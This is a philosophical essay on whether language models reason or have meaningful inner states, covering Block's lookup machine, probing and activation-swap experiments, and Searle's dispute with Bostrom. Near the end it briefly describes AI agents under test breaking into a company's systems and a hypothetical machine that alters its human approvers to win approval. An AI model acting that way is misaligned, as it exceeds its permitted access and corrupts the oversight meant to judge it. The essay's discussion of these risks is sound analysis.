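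People may make this simple inference without noticing. In a 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, participants saw a sentence of the form "If p, then q" for two and a half seconds. The second premise, p, then appeared for only 50 milliseconds, between images that kept them from consciously seeing it. This made them readier to respond to q. When q appeared as the second premise instead, they were no readier to respond to p, which does not follow from the two premises. If they had merely associated the two halves of the sentence, we would expect the effect in both directions. The difference suggests that people are sensitive to logical form even when they are not thinking about it, although being readier to respond to q is not the same as concluding it.

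The two kinds of result are compatible, because "if p, then q" is about as easy as logic gets, while many syllogisms are hard. When people cannot easily see whether a conclusion follows, they seem to judge it by whether it is true. This is often sensible, since someone who wants to know about spaniels has no reason to ignore what she already knows about them. She does have a reason if she wants to know whether an argument about spaniels is valid.

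In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported similar effects in the language models of the time, which reasoned more accurately when familiar content supported the logically correct answer. Such belief bias tells us little about whether a machine's states have content. People also have trouble ignoring the subject when they reason, so the bias does not show that the models failed to reason. It is also weak evidence that they understood the subject, because a system that had learned only which sentences usually go together would favour familiar conclusions too.

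It is more useful to ask whether a system can handle an argument without the help of familiar words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, observe that superficial changes to a problem can make a model's performance collapse. Suppose a model accepts that all spaniels are animals because all spaniels are dogs and all dogs are animals. If it can't also conclude that all plons are snools when told that all plons are trebbits and all trebbits are snools, it may not have mastered the pattern. Millière and Buckner also warn that a system may have an ability and still fail for an unrelated reason. A person who understands the argument about plons may give the wrong answer because she misread "trebbits".

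### Steps that do not fit the problem

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can look like the premises from which a model draws its conclusion. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's group tested whether they serve that purpose, using small models trained to find routes through mazes. The group trained some models on mazes paired with correct records of a search for the route, and others on mazes paired with records from different mazes, whose steps had nothing to do with the problem.

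The models trained on irrelevant steps found correct routes about as often as those trained on correct steps, and did better on some kinds of maze that were unlike the training examples. If the irrelevant steps helped, it cannot have been because they were true of the maze. Writing them may have let the models do more computation before answering. Even when a model wrote correct steps, then, a reader would have had no good reason to think it had worked out its route from them.

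A route is correct only if it avoids the walls, so a model that reliably finds routes must be sensitive to where the walls are. The experiment therefore does not rule out that something in the models was about the maze. It separates this sensitivity from the written steps, which a reader is likely to mistake for it.

We cannot assume that the result extends to large language models. They learn from a great deal of human writing, in which one step usually bears on the next, so they may learn to use the steps they have already written when they continue. The small models learned a single task, and half of them learned it from steps that were useless as a guide to the maze. But the result does rule out, for models of any size, the assumption that a sensible-looking series of steps must have produced the answer. Testing whether it did requires changing the steps in the model concerned and seeing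 what happens to the answer.

### Proofs checked by form alone

Mathematics is the hardest case for anyone who thinks good reasoning depends on understanding. A mathematician can give a proof written in a formal language to a *proof checker*, a program that tests whether every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. Like the hyphen device, the checker works only with form. If the proof passes and the checker works properly, the theorem follows from the axioms.

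A proof checker is stricter than most human readers. Because the intermediate steps are missing, it would reject an inference straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, which Boghossian thought no ordinary person could make. It is also immune to belief bias, since it has no beliefs about the theorem. Yet nobody supposes that the checker takes the axioms to support any conclusion.

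In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results by one of its models. Many came with machine-checked proofs. For the rest, readers have to rely on mathematicians to follow the argument and look for mistakes, which is slow and fallible. Once a machine has verified a proof, it no longer matters how persuasive the text is or whether a person or a program wrote it.

But someone still has to make sure that the checked theorem is the one we wanted. Mathematicians have long wondered whether there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone states this in a formal language and mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The statement then has a very short proof, because odd numbers go on forever in steps of two. The checker will accept the proof, but the question about primes will remain open, and one has to know what a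 prime number is to notice the mistake.

Checking a proof also reveals little about how it was produced, since even a proof typed at random would establish its theorem if it were valid. But nobody would find a long proof by typing at random, so part of the explanation for how the model found one must be that it tends to try promising steps. It might do so because it understands the mathematics, or because it has learned which formal patterns tend to lead to a proof. We can't determine which by checking the proof, because the finished proof would be the same either way.

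We could learn more by asking the model about its proof. A mathematician who understands a theorem can usually say which assumptions it needs, what would go wrong without them, and why the theorem matters. If she found a three-line proof of a famous problem about primes, she would also be suspicious and check that she had defined "prime" correctly.

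## Whether the inner process matters, and what is found inside language models

People who define intelligence by performance do not need to know how a model found a proof. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block tried to refute them by describing a machine that gives perfect results by a method nobody would call intelligent.

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers goes through all of them and records those in which one speaker's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write only what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then only has to search the recordings to reply.

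1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its next sentence, B.
3. The interrogator replies with C.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.

The machine continues like this until the hour is up. It would pass Turing's test and also meet a stricter standard that Block devised, the capacity to reply sensibly to anything an interrogator might type, which does not depend on a judge who may be easy to fool. But Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and he credits any clever pun it makes to the programmer who thought of it.

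The list would have far more entries than the observable universe has atoms, of which there are about 10^80. Using only the 26 letters and a space, there are 27^100, or about 10^143, strings of 100 characters. Most of these are gibberish, but the list would still be enormous without them. Block assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which makes 10^1500 conversations.

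### What the example supports

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He claims only that some processes are not good enough, not that the process must resemble ours. In his view, if we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, and then discovered that they processed information very differently from us, it would be mere prejudice to decide that they had never been intelligent.

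He supports this with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. In fact, Jones uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the two are playing each other. We stop admiring his chess when we find out, although his moves are as good as before.

Like Jones, the machine borrows its performance from someone else, but Block thinks its basic fault is that it only matches sentences and copies out the next one. It would be just as unintelligent if its list of conversations had come into existence by a cosmic accident. A machine that people had equipped to learn and solve problems could have intelligence of its own, just as children do even though they owe a great deal to their parents. Block admits that he cannot say exactly how rich a process has to be to count as intelligent, but he can still rule this one out, just as we can reject a definition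 of life that includes paper clips without having a better one.

If Block is right, intelligence requires a certain kind of inner organisation, but he has not shown that it requires semantic content. Suppose one calculator stores the answers to all one million sums of two numbers below 1,000, while another adds column by column and carries. They display the same answers but are organised differently. A wrong entry in the first produces one wrong answer, whereas a fault in the second's carrying produces hundreds of thousands. Yet the second calculator may have no more semantic content than the first.

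Defenders of the first premise could say that the lookup machine is unintelligent because it has no idea what its conversations are about. It probably has no idea, but its crude way of working explains equally well why we judge it unintelligent, so we can't tell from the example which of the two matters. Unlike Searle, Block thinks that some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent.

### Does it matter that nobody could build the machine?

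One objection is that such a machine is physically impossible. Block answers that his argument only requires it to be logically possible. The view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly is a view about what intelligence consists in, so an imaginary case can refute it.

Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that the sensible replies come from a process that avoids an explosion in the amount of searching. This excludes the lookup machine, but Block points out that it also makes intelligence depend partly on the process, which is his conclusion.

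Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. One possible flaw in that behaviour is that the machine could not discuss this morning's news if its programmers finished their work last year. Block had considered this case and answered that a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years may still be intelligent. He also thought that programmers could in principle list every sequence of sights and sounds, since senses that register only limited detail can receive only finitely many sequences in a given time. The list could then control a robot that responded to its surroundings.

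If no lookup table could hold a long conversation in our universe, any real machine that holds one must work in some other way. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, applies this to the rule book in Searle's Chinese Room. People can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite book that answers them all must contain a method of multiplying instead of a list of answers. A finite list could cover the questions that fit in an hour, but Choi calculates that even conversations of a hundred words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, would require 10^400 entries.

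Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its description stays the same size while the number of different correct answers it can give grows without limit. A lookup table only memorises, because it has to grow with the number of answers. This usefully describes the organisation that Block's machine lacks. Choi also claims that, wherever we can specify which answers are correct, meaning is just the arrangement of operations that produces them. Searle would not accept this, since he granted that the man in the room gives correct answers but denied that he understands Chinese.

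We can therefore treat good conversation as strong evidence of inner organisation, even if Block is right that intelligence does not consist in conversing well.

### Pelczar's defence of input and output

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Michael Pelczar accepts the conclusion that Block thought absurd. He imagines that surgeons replace your brain with a computer running an enormous set of spreadsheets. Each row pairs a possible state of your senses with an instruction to your muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. Your body goes on behaving exactly as it would have. Pelczar thinks the resulting creature has your beliefs, desires and intelligence, because the same inputs still produce the same outputs. He treats consciousness as a separate question.

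One of his arguments starts from the common view that beliefs and desires directly cause our behaviour. He says that the features of a brain that directly control behaviour are its input-output features, and that the wiring in between matters only because it supports them. He concludes that our beliefs and desires are input-output features.

Pelczar also argues from evolution. Natural selection favoured brains for their intelligence and other mental abilities, and also for making bodies behave in useful ways. Their wiring mattered only where it affected behaviour or the use of resources such as energy. He infers that mental abilities are the same thing as the input-output features that make us behave usefully.

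This argument proves less than it seems to. Natural selection favoured photosynthesis because it supplies plants with sugar, but some plants take their sugar from fungi instead and do not photosynthesise. The word "photosynthesis" refers to a particular way of getting sugar, and "thinking" may likewise refer to a particular way of producing useful behaviour.

Pelczar sees that his opponents can say this, but he asks them why the inner wiring matters and finds the usual reasons inadequate. Some say that a lookup table is too inefficient to think. He replies that warm-blooded animals use more energy to control their temperature than cold-blooded ones do, but both control it. Likewise, a system that needed a galaxy of spreadsheets might still be thinking, though very inefficiently. His reply seems right, and it counts against anyone who makes efficiency itself the requirement for thinking.

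Others say that a lookup table cannot reason. In Pelczar's example, someone who believes that the rooster is crowing, and that the sun is about to rise if the rooster crows, infers that the sun is about to rise. This is an inference only if the conclusion depends on the other two beliefs. Pelczar claims that the spreadsheet creature's states depend on one another in the same way as yours do.

I doubt this. Suppose that on the sheet now open, the creature's answers to "Is the rooster crowing?" and "Is the sun about to rise?" are both "yes". If we changed the first answer to "no", the second would stay the same. If we could change the corresponding belief in a person who had inferred the sunrise from the crowing, we would expect her to become less sure about the sunrise. Pelczar could reply that if the rooster had been silent, a different sheet would be open, with different answers to both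 questions. That is true, but the answers would differ because whoever wrote the sheets had worked out both. Similarly, two newspapers that buy their forecasts from one agency will agree about the weather, although neither forecast depends on the other.

This seems to me the best reason to think that reasoning requires more than the right inputs and outputs. Reasoning also requires some states inside the system to depend on others. We can still state this requirement without mentioning meaning, and researchers can test whether a machine meets it. The results should interest Pelczar too, since nobody can try every possible input, and knowing how a system works helps us predict what it would do with the untried ones.

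### Why language models are not lookup tables

Millière and Buckner argue against the suspicion that language models, having learned from so much human writing, find answers in it much as Block's machine does. They accept that models memorise some passages word for word, but reply that models also produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise.

In 2025 John Morris and colleagues estimated that limit at about 3.6 bits for each of a model's adjustable numbers, or parameters. They trained hundreds of models on increasing amounts of data. The models memorised until they had no more room, and then memorised less of each text as they began to pick up general patterns. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could memorise about 450 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop but is far too little to hold a list of 10^143 strings.

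New text is evidence of organisation when it also answers a question that nobody has asked before. Novelty alone is not enough, since a program that picked words at random would also produce new text. But Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who grants that models are not lookup tables and says that they only *interpolate*, or fill gaps between examples they have seen. An estate agent who knows what two-bedroom and four-bedroom flats cost can estimate the price of one with three bedrooms, but she may not be able to value a lighthouse. We cannot easily tell from a correct answer whether the question fell between the model's training examples or outside them, because few people know what was in the training data.

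### Reading a network and changing it

A language model's *activations* are the vectors that its layers produce as it processes a text. They last only during that processing, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

Researchers can look for information in a model's activations by *probing*. They record the activations as the model processes many texts for which they already know some fact, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Then they train a simpler program, called a probe, to predict that fact from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain the information.

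But the network may not use the information a probe finds. We can tell from the wear on a stone staircase which side people usually walk on, though the staircase does nothing with this information. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes. For example, a model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner report that models became worse at such agreement when researchers erased the information about grammatical number from their activations, so the models must have been using it.

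A state with semantic content can be mistaken, so we have to ask whether any given state inside a language model carries information, whether the model uses that information, and whether the state could be wrong.

### Othello and a robot on a grid

The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a board game played with black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move traps and turns over one or more of the opponent's discs, so a list of moves such as F5, D6, C3 does not record the current colour of each disc. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on such lists, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), note that there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Probes that received only the model's activations classified each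 square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

Li's group then altered the activations to correspond to a board with one disc's colour flipped. The model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the training data. The activations therefore contained information about the board, and the model used it to predict moves.

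A probe is a program that learns, so it might compute some of what we credit to the model. If the activations stored only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could replay them and work out the board. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard tested for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024). Their models learned to write short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training texts showed the grid before and after each program ran, but never in between. By the end of training, 92.4 per cent of the programs were correct, and probes could recover the robot's intermediate positions from the activations.

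Jin and Rinard then changed the meanings of the instructions, as if "left" meant "right", and trained new probes to recover the resulting positions. If the original probes had only been extracting the instructions and computing their effects, the new ones should have done about as well. They did clearly worse, which suggests that the model had already computed the effects of the instructions with their original meanings. This is good evidence that the information was in the model, but weaker evidence that the model used it, because they changed what the probes had to find and not the model's activations.

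### Exchanging a spider for an ant

These models were small, and each learned a single task. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described similar experiments on some of the company's commercial models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for states that a model can put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated which change in the activations makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that word immediately or later. They could then list the words that a model was ready to produce at any point, including words that never appeared in its answer.

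For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and the word "spider" showed up in its middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left everything else alone, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new step in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

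Exchanging the pattern for "spider" took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers directly, by a median of about 17 per cent. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used this to find the number of legs. If the exchange had worked only by altering a trace of the answer 8 already present in the "spider" pattern, both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

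Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different tasks draw on the same state. When they swapped France for China in that state, the model answered three questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The models may handle small numbers differently, or the method may fail to identify how they represent them.

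Block's machine has nothing like this. Replacing one of its stored answers would change no other answer. In the language models, changing one state often changes the answers to several questions, each in the appropriate way. So these models have at least some of the organisation that the spreadsheet creature lacks, and a sceptic who thinks that they only fill gaps between remembered answers has to explain why they so often do so through an intermediate concept, such as "spider".

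The same research shows that a state can carry information that the model does not use for a particular task. When the models read passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the activations whatever the task was. After the researchers replaced it with "French", a model that had correctly identified the language as Spanish said it was French. Asked for a famous author in the language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence, so it must have tracked the language in some other way for those tasks. A researcher who had only probed for "Spanish" would have found it in every case and might have concluded that every task depended on it.

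The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of conscious access in the brain, but Gurnee and his colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. They acknowledge that their method mostly finds concepts named by a single token. Because the method identifies states by the words they lead to, it leaves open whether the state that leads to "spider" is about spiders or only about the word.

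### Predicting orbits without gravity

Other experiments give reason not to infer too much from success. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems governed by Newton's law of gravitation. It became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. The forces were wrong, and the formula the researchers found to fit them made no physical sense. When they used a different sample of solar systems, they got a different formula.

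A model that had discovered Newton's law should have found the new task easy, since the law relates force to the masses and the distance. This one seems to have learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting paths and little else. Vafa and his colleagues found something similar with Othello. When they trained a model further to report the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the boards it reported tended to allow the same legal moves as the real ones. It seems to have learned what mattered for the next move better than it had learned the position.

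These results limit how much general knowledge we can infer from accurate predictions, but they do not show that the models' states lack content. Johannes Kepler worked out the shapes of the planets' orbits decades before Newton published the law of gravitation, and his thoughts were about planets. A model could likewise have states about a planet's position but none about the force on it. The experiment does suggest that we should assess content separately for each subject. A language model may have a state that it uses flexibly for one subject and only rules of thumb for another, and we could not tell them apart from good scores alone.

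### Could any of these states be mistaken?

The experiments on Othello and on Anthropic's models establish that certain states carry information and that the models use it. It is harder to establish by experiment whether such a state can also be mistaken. When Li's group altered the Othello model's activations, the model predicted moves that were illegal in the actual game. The natural explanation is that it was now wrong about the colour of a disc. If so, the illegal moves it predicts should be ones that would be legal if the disc had the other colour.

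Someone who denies that the model has content can say that the researchers replaced a state that leads to one set of moves with a state that leads to another, and that neither is right or wrong except to someone following the game. To answer this, we need a reason to say that the state is *supposed* to match the board. On theories that derive content from a state's information and history, the model's training provides that reason, so the altered state is mistaken. If content requires consciousness, as Searle thought, changing activations will not show that the model has content.

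Goldstein and Levinstein compare research of this kind with the leading theories of representation, setting aside those that treat representation as basic or derive it from conscious experience. They conclude that the evidence that language models represent the world is quite strong. They are less sure that the models have beliefs and desires, because these also require stable dispositions to act, for which the evidence is inconclusive.

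Replacing "Spanish" with "French" shows how hard it can be to say what a model believes. Afterward, the model labeled the passage French but continued it in Spanish. We might say that it mistakenly believed the passage was French, that it knew the passage was Spanish but misreported it, or that different parts of the network had different information and the model as a whole had no view. The first premise requires only that an intelligent thing have states with content of its own, so a model could satisfy it even if the last description is correct.

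## Whether the disagreement is only about the word intelligence

Two people can agree that a language model carries information about spiders and uses it to answer questions, but disagree about whether the model is intelligent. They may only mean different things by "intelligent". Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) describes a way to find out whether a dispute is of this kind.

Chalmers calls a dispute *verbal* when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. His best-known example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left,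 because the squirrel faces him throughout. Once people have distinguished these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

Asking for definitions may not reveal this, since people often cannot define the words they use. Chalmers suggests banning the word instead.

1. Neither side may use the disputed word or its synonyms.
2. They look for a sentence in the remaining words that they still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about before.
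3. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence. If they find none, it probably was.

Two neighbours who disagree about whether a third is a thief may still disagree about whether he took the bicycle if they stop using the word "thief". But people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else they can state without the word "planet". Chalmers allows that some words may be so basic that no others can express the disagreement, and he thinks "conscious" may be one of them. People who disagree about whether mice are conscious seem to disagree about mice, even if they cannot put the question in simpler terms. He calls such disputes *bedrock*.

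### Banning "intelligence"

When each side has its own definition, Chalmers replaces the banned word with each definition in turn. People who define intelligence by performance would say "performs well across tasks". Those who think intelligence requires semantic content would include "has states that mean something to it", which is the part their opponents dispute. Their full definition would need to say more, since a frog might have such states without counting as intelligent.

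| Who disagrees, and about what | Performs well across tasks? | Has states that mean something to it? | Does the dispute survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle and Legg and Hutter, on the Chinese Room | Both can say yes | Searle says no; Legg and Hutter take no position | No |
| Floridi and Legg and Hutter, on a successful AI system | Both can say yes | Floridi says no; Legg and Hutter take no position | No |
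| Feser and Chen and colleagues, on language models | Feser need not deny it | Feser says no; Chen and colleagues treat performance as evidence of understanding | Yes |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye and Cappelen and Dever, on ChatGPT | Not in dispute | Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that it has the intentions that meaning requires; Cappelen and Dever think it has them | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues and a sceptic who thinks models only fill gaps between examples | They disagree | Not in dispute | Yes |

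The argument against machine intelligence does badly on this test. Its first premise is that anything intelligent has states with content of its own. If "intelligent" means "has states that mean something to it", this premise is trivial, and the conclusion only repeats the second premise, that running a program does not by itself produce such states. If "intelligent" means "performs well across tasks", the first premise is substantive, but Searle could not accept it, because he designed the Chinese Room to answer well without understanding.

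A defender could reply that he means neither of these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* suggests that intelligence is the capacity to think extensively and well, and that thinking well involves "true representation". This makes the premise true by definition, which will not persuade anyone who uses the word differently. A more promising definition is that intelligence is whatever explains people's success across tasks. The premise then implies that states with semantic content are part of the explanation, and the example of the customers who all knew when the shop closed gives us some reason to believe this. But a machine that succeeded in another way would lack only our way of succeeding, and we would need a further reason to care about that.

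Chalmers would also want us to ban the phrase "states that mean something". He thinks we should ask what we want semantic content to explain and which states can explain it, rather than what semantic content really is. On this approach, we should judge the theory that content depends on a history of selection by how much it explains. It does not fail merely because Swampman, the accidental copy of a person, seems to mean what he says. The remaining dispute about the Othello model is whether its states can be mistaken, and whether they would have to be capable of becoming conscious to have content. If Searle is right that they would, the dispute becomes one about consciousness, and changing the words again may not clarify it.

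### Searle's review of Bostrom

In October 2014, The New York Review of Books published Searle's review of Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had warned that machines far better than us in nearly every domain might destroy us. Searle answered that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and so pose no real danger of rising up and killing us by themselves. The longest quotations from his argument are in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

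1. A superintelligence that maliciously set out to destroy us would need a real motive.
2. Nothing can have a real motive without being conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious.

Searle also argued that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess because it was conscious of nothing, whereas Kasparov had to be conscious that his queen was under threat.

In reply, MIRI asks you to imagine standing on a life-size chessboard while Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that could crush you. You would care which moves it was likely to make, not whether it met someone's definition of a chess player. If we ban the words "play", "motive" and "intelligence", Searle and Bostrom no longer disagree about much. Bostrom thought a machine could have true intentionality, but he said in a footnote that the question did not seem relevant to his concerns. He worried that a machine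 might be so good at finding ways to bring about some outcome that it treated people as resources or competition.

Stuart Russell, also quoted by MIRI, said that the main concern was "the ability to make high-quality decisions", not consciousness. A system that pursues a goal we specify may sacrifice things we forgot to mention. For example, a program designed only to cut a warehouse's heating bill might let the pipes freeze. Harm like this can happen without malice. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of decisions in forty-five minutes and lost the firm $440 million.

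The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) put the objection most directly in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, writing that Searle "has this backwards" because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. He pointed out that Google had gone to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe, which would be necessary whether or not a car has motives. He also worried about computers that change whatever approves their actions. For example, a machine whose goal is to win people's approval might alter the people instead of doing what they want, even if it hated no one.

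Searle's conclusion about danger therefore follows only if harmful behaviour requires content or consciousness. That is hard for him to claim, because he accepted in the same review that a computer without consciousness could fly a plane or drive a car, and a computer that can drive a car can also run someone over. Someone who thinks that machines without content will always be less capable than people could defend the conclusion better, but would have to give up the assumption that a machine without understanding could behave exactly like a person.

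Others have defended the thought behind the review. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) wrote that computers do not care about anything, cannot be malicious, and are not dangerous in the way that snakes and hired killers are. But snakes are not malicious either. They do have needs, which may make some kinds of attack more likely, but a virus can kill people without caring whether it survives. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes Searle to mean that computers are dangerous only when people misuse them, as they can misuse other tools. This is more plausible, but "misuse" has to cover accidents as well as crimes, and it then includes nearly everything Bostrom feared.

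In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into a real company's systems without their developer intending it. The company had the same damage to deal with whether or not the agents knew what they were doing. So even if Searle is right that computers have no psychology, it does not follow that machines will do harm only when someone wants them to. The break-in does not refute Searle's claim, because it does not show that the agents had beliefs or motives. It also does not show that machines could destroy humanity.

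Floridi replied to the review in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know, and called them "no cleverer than a toaster". But he thought the pressing question was what they can achieve without understanding anything. We have reshaped our surroundings to suit them, he argued, so they can replace us at more and more tasks. In his answer, Searle objected instead to Floridi's view of reality as informational. He argued that all information depends on conscious minds, either because it is in someone's thoughts or because people put it into books, computers and gauges. Two philosophers can therefore agree that machines have no intelligence and still draw very different conclusions about how much the machines matter.

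Selmer Bringsjord tried to refute Searle's criticisms of both books, and Pietarinen (2016), in *What your computer still can't know*, then tried to refute Bringsjord. Pietarinen argued that Bostrom and Floridi both assume that meaning is universal. He also argued that signs carry information only in connection with the minds that interpret them. This claim about where content comes from would help Searle with the second premise, but it gives us no more reason to feel safe, because a machine can act on a sign without interpreting it, as a missile does when it follows a heat source.

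Some of Searle's claims matter even if he was wrong about danger. If machines have no motives, it makes no sense to punish them, and we should hold their makers and users responsible. MIRI adds that we can predict what bears will do without knowing whether they are conscious, but we need to know that to decide how to treat them. The same may be true of machines.

### Will success extend to new cases?

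One practical reason to ask whether a machine understands something is to find out whether it will cope with untested cases. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, describe a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but can only guess on everyone else's. Her tutor will suspect that she has memorised the answers. Sceptics often reason the same way about language models that fail when a task is changed slightly.

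Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, warn, as Millière and Buckner do, that a failure need not mean that the ability is missing. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens and not as separate letters. The error seems to come from the form of the input more than from an inability to count. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and some models gave it even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother had died. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although Noah built the Ark.

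These comparisons show that one bad mistake does not prove a lack of reasoning, but not that people and models make such mistakes for the same reason. A model that made enough of them would be hard to trust whatever the reason. It is also difficult to say how different a problem must be from those a model has seen before it counts as new, though changing the names in a familiar puzzle from Anna and Ben to Carla and David is a weak test.

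Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should expect odd failures even from very capable machines. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, but they deny that it can be measured on one scale. To give a system a single score, we would have to list every kind of task, decide how much each should count, and add up the results. One way of doing this might give the system a score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable way might give it a very different score. People do badly at many possible tasks, such as detecting electric fields in water or calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and we tend to leave these off the list.

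They call an intelligence *familiar* or *strange* depending on how closely it resembles ours. It can be familiar on the outside, if it succeeds and fails where we do, or on the inside, if it works as we do. An octopus is stranger than a dog, and they think AI is stranger than either. They borrow from Susan Schneider the idea of a "savant" system, which far exceeds people in some areas and falls well short of them in others. Such a machine might never go through a stage of resembling an ordinary person, so people who wait for that stage may not notice how capable it has become.

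If they are right, "performs well across tasks" is also too vague to settle many disputes, and we may need to ban it. Chen and his colleagues could then say which tasks language models do well, their critics could say which they do badly, and neither would have to decide how much each task counts. Some comparisons would still be easy, because a system that does at least as well as another at every task and better at some comes out ahead however we weight the tasks. The definition doesn't entirely avoid the question of content, since it mentions the use of information, and Searle thought that computers contain information only because of us.

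Chilson and Schwitzgebel support their view with image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Critics have concluded that these programs never learned what the labels mean. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to our optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that we lack general intelligence.

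This is a fair assessment of the classifiers, but it should worry anyone who relies on them. We know roughly when people make mistakes. For example, we slow down in fog because we know other drivers cannot see well. We know much less about when a strange intelligence will fail, so a good record on familiar cases gives us less assurance about new ones. Learning that some of its states have content would not help much, since the content might be unlike ours or cover only part of a subject. Knowing how the system works would help more, and we can investigate that without deciding whether to call it intelligent.

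### Taking a machine's word, and asking for its reasons

Suppose you ask a language model when the last train leaves and get the answer 11.40. If you believe it because the model is usually right about trains, you are relying on the model as you would on a clock, and it does not matter whether its words mean anything to it. A clock can be wrong but cannot lie. We often rely on people in another way. A friend who tells you when the train leaves gives you her word, and if she believes it leaves at some other time, she has lied.

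Philosophers call what the friend gives you *testimony*. If testimony requires someone to present a claim as true, then a machine without content of its own cannot give it, however accurate the machine is. Content alone would not be enough either, since a court clerk who reads out a witness's statement understands every word but does not vouch for it. We would also have to know whether the machine has something like beliefs, and whether it stands behind what it says. So the question of whether a machine can give testimony remains even if we stop using the word "intelligence", and knowing how well the machine performs does not answer it.

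We also expect people to have reasons and to change their minds when those reasons turn out to be bad. If a loan officer refuses you a loan because she misread your income as too low, she should reconsider when you show her the mistake. We can ask for some of this from a program that doesn't understand what an income is. We can correct the figure, run the program again, and see whether the decision changes. We should not simply trust the reason it prints, because the maze experiments showed that a model's written steps may not be what led to its answer.

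But we would also criticise the loan officer if she ignored the correction, because we think she can see why it matters. If Boghossian is right, seeing why it matters requires thoughts that can be true or false. It may require more, since a dog may well have thoughts about its dinner, and we do not ask it to justify them. A bank that lets a program decide therefore still needs someone who can answer for the decision, unless the program can do more than change its output when the figures change.

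### Are thin beliefs enough?

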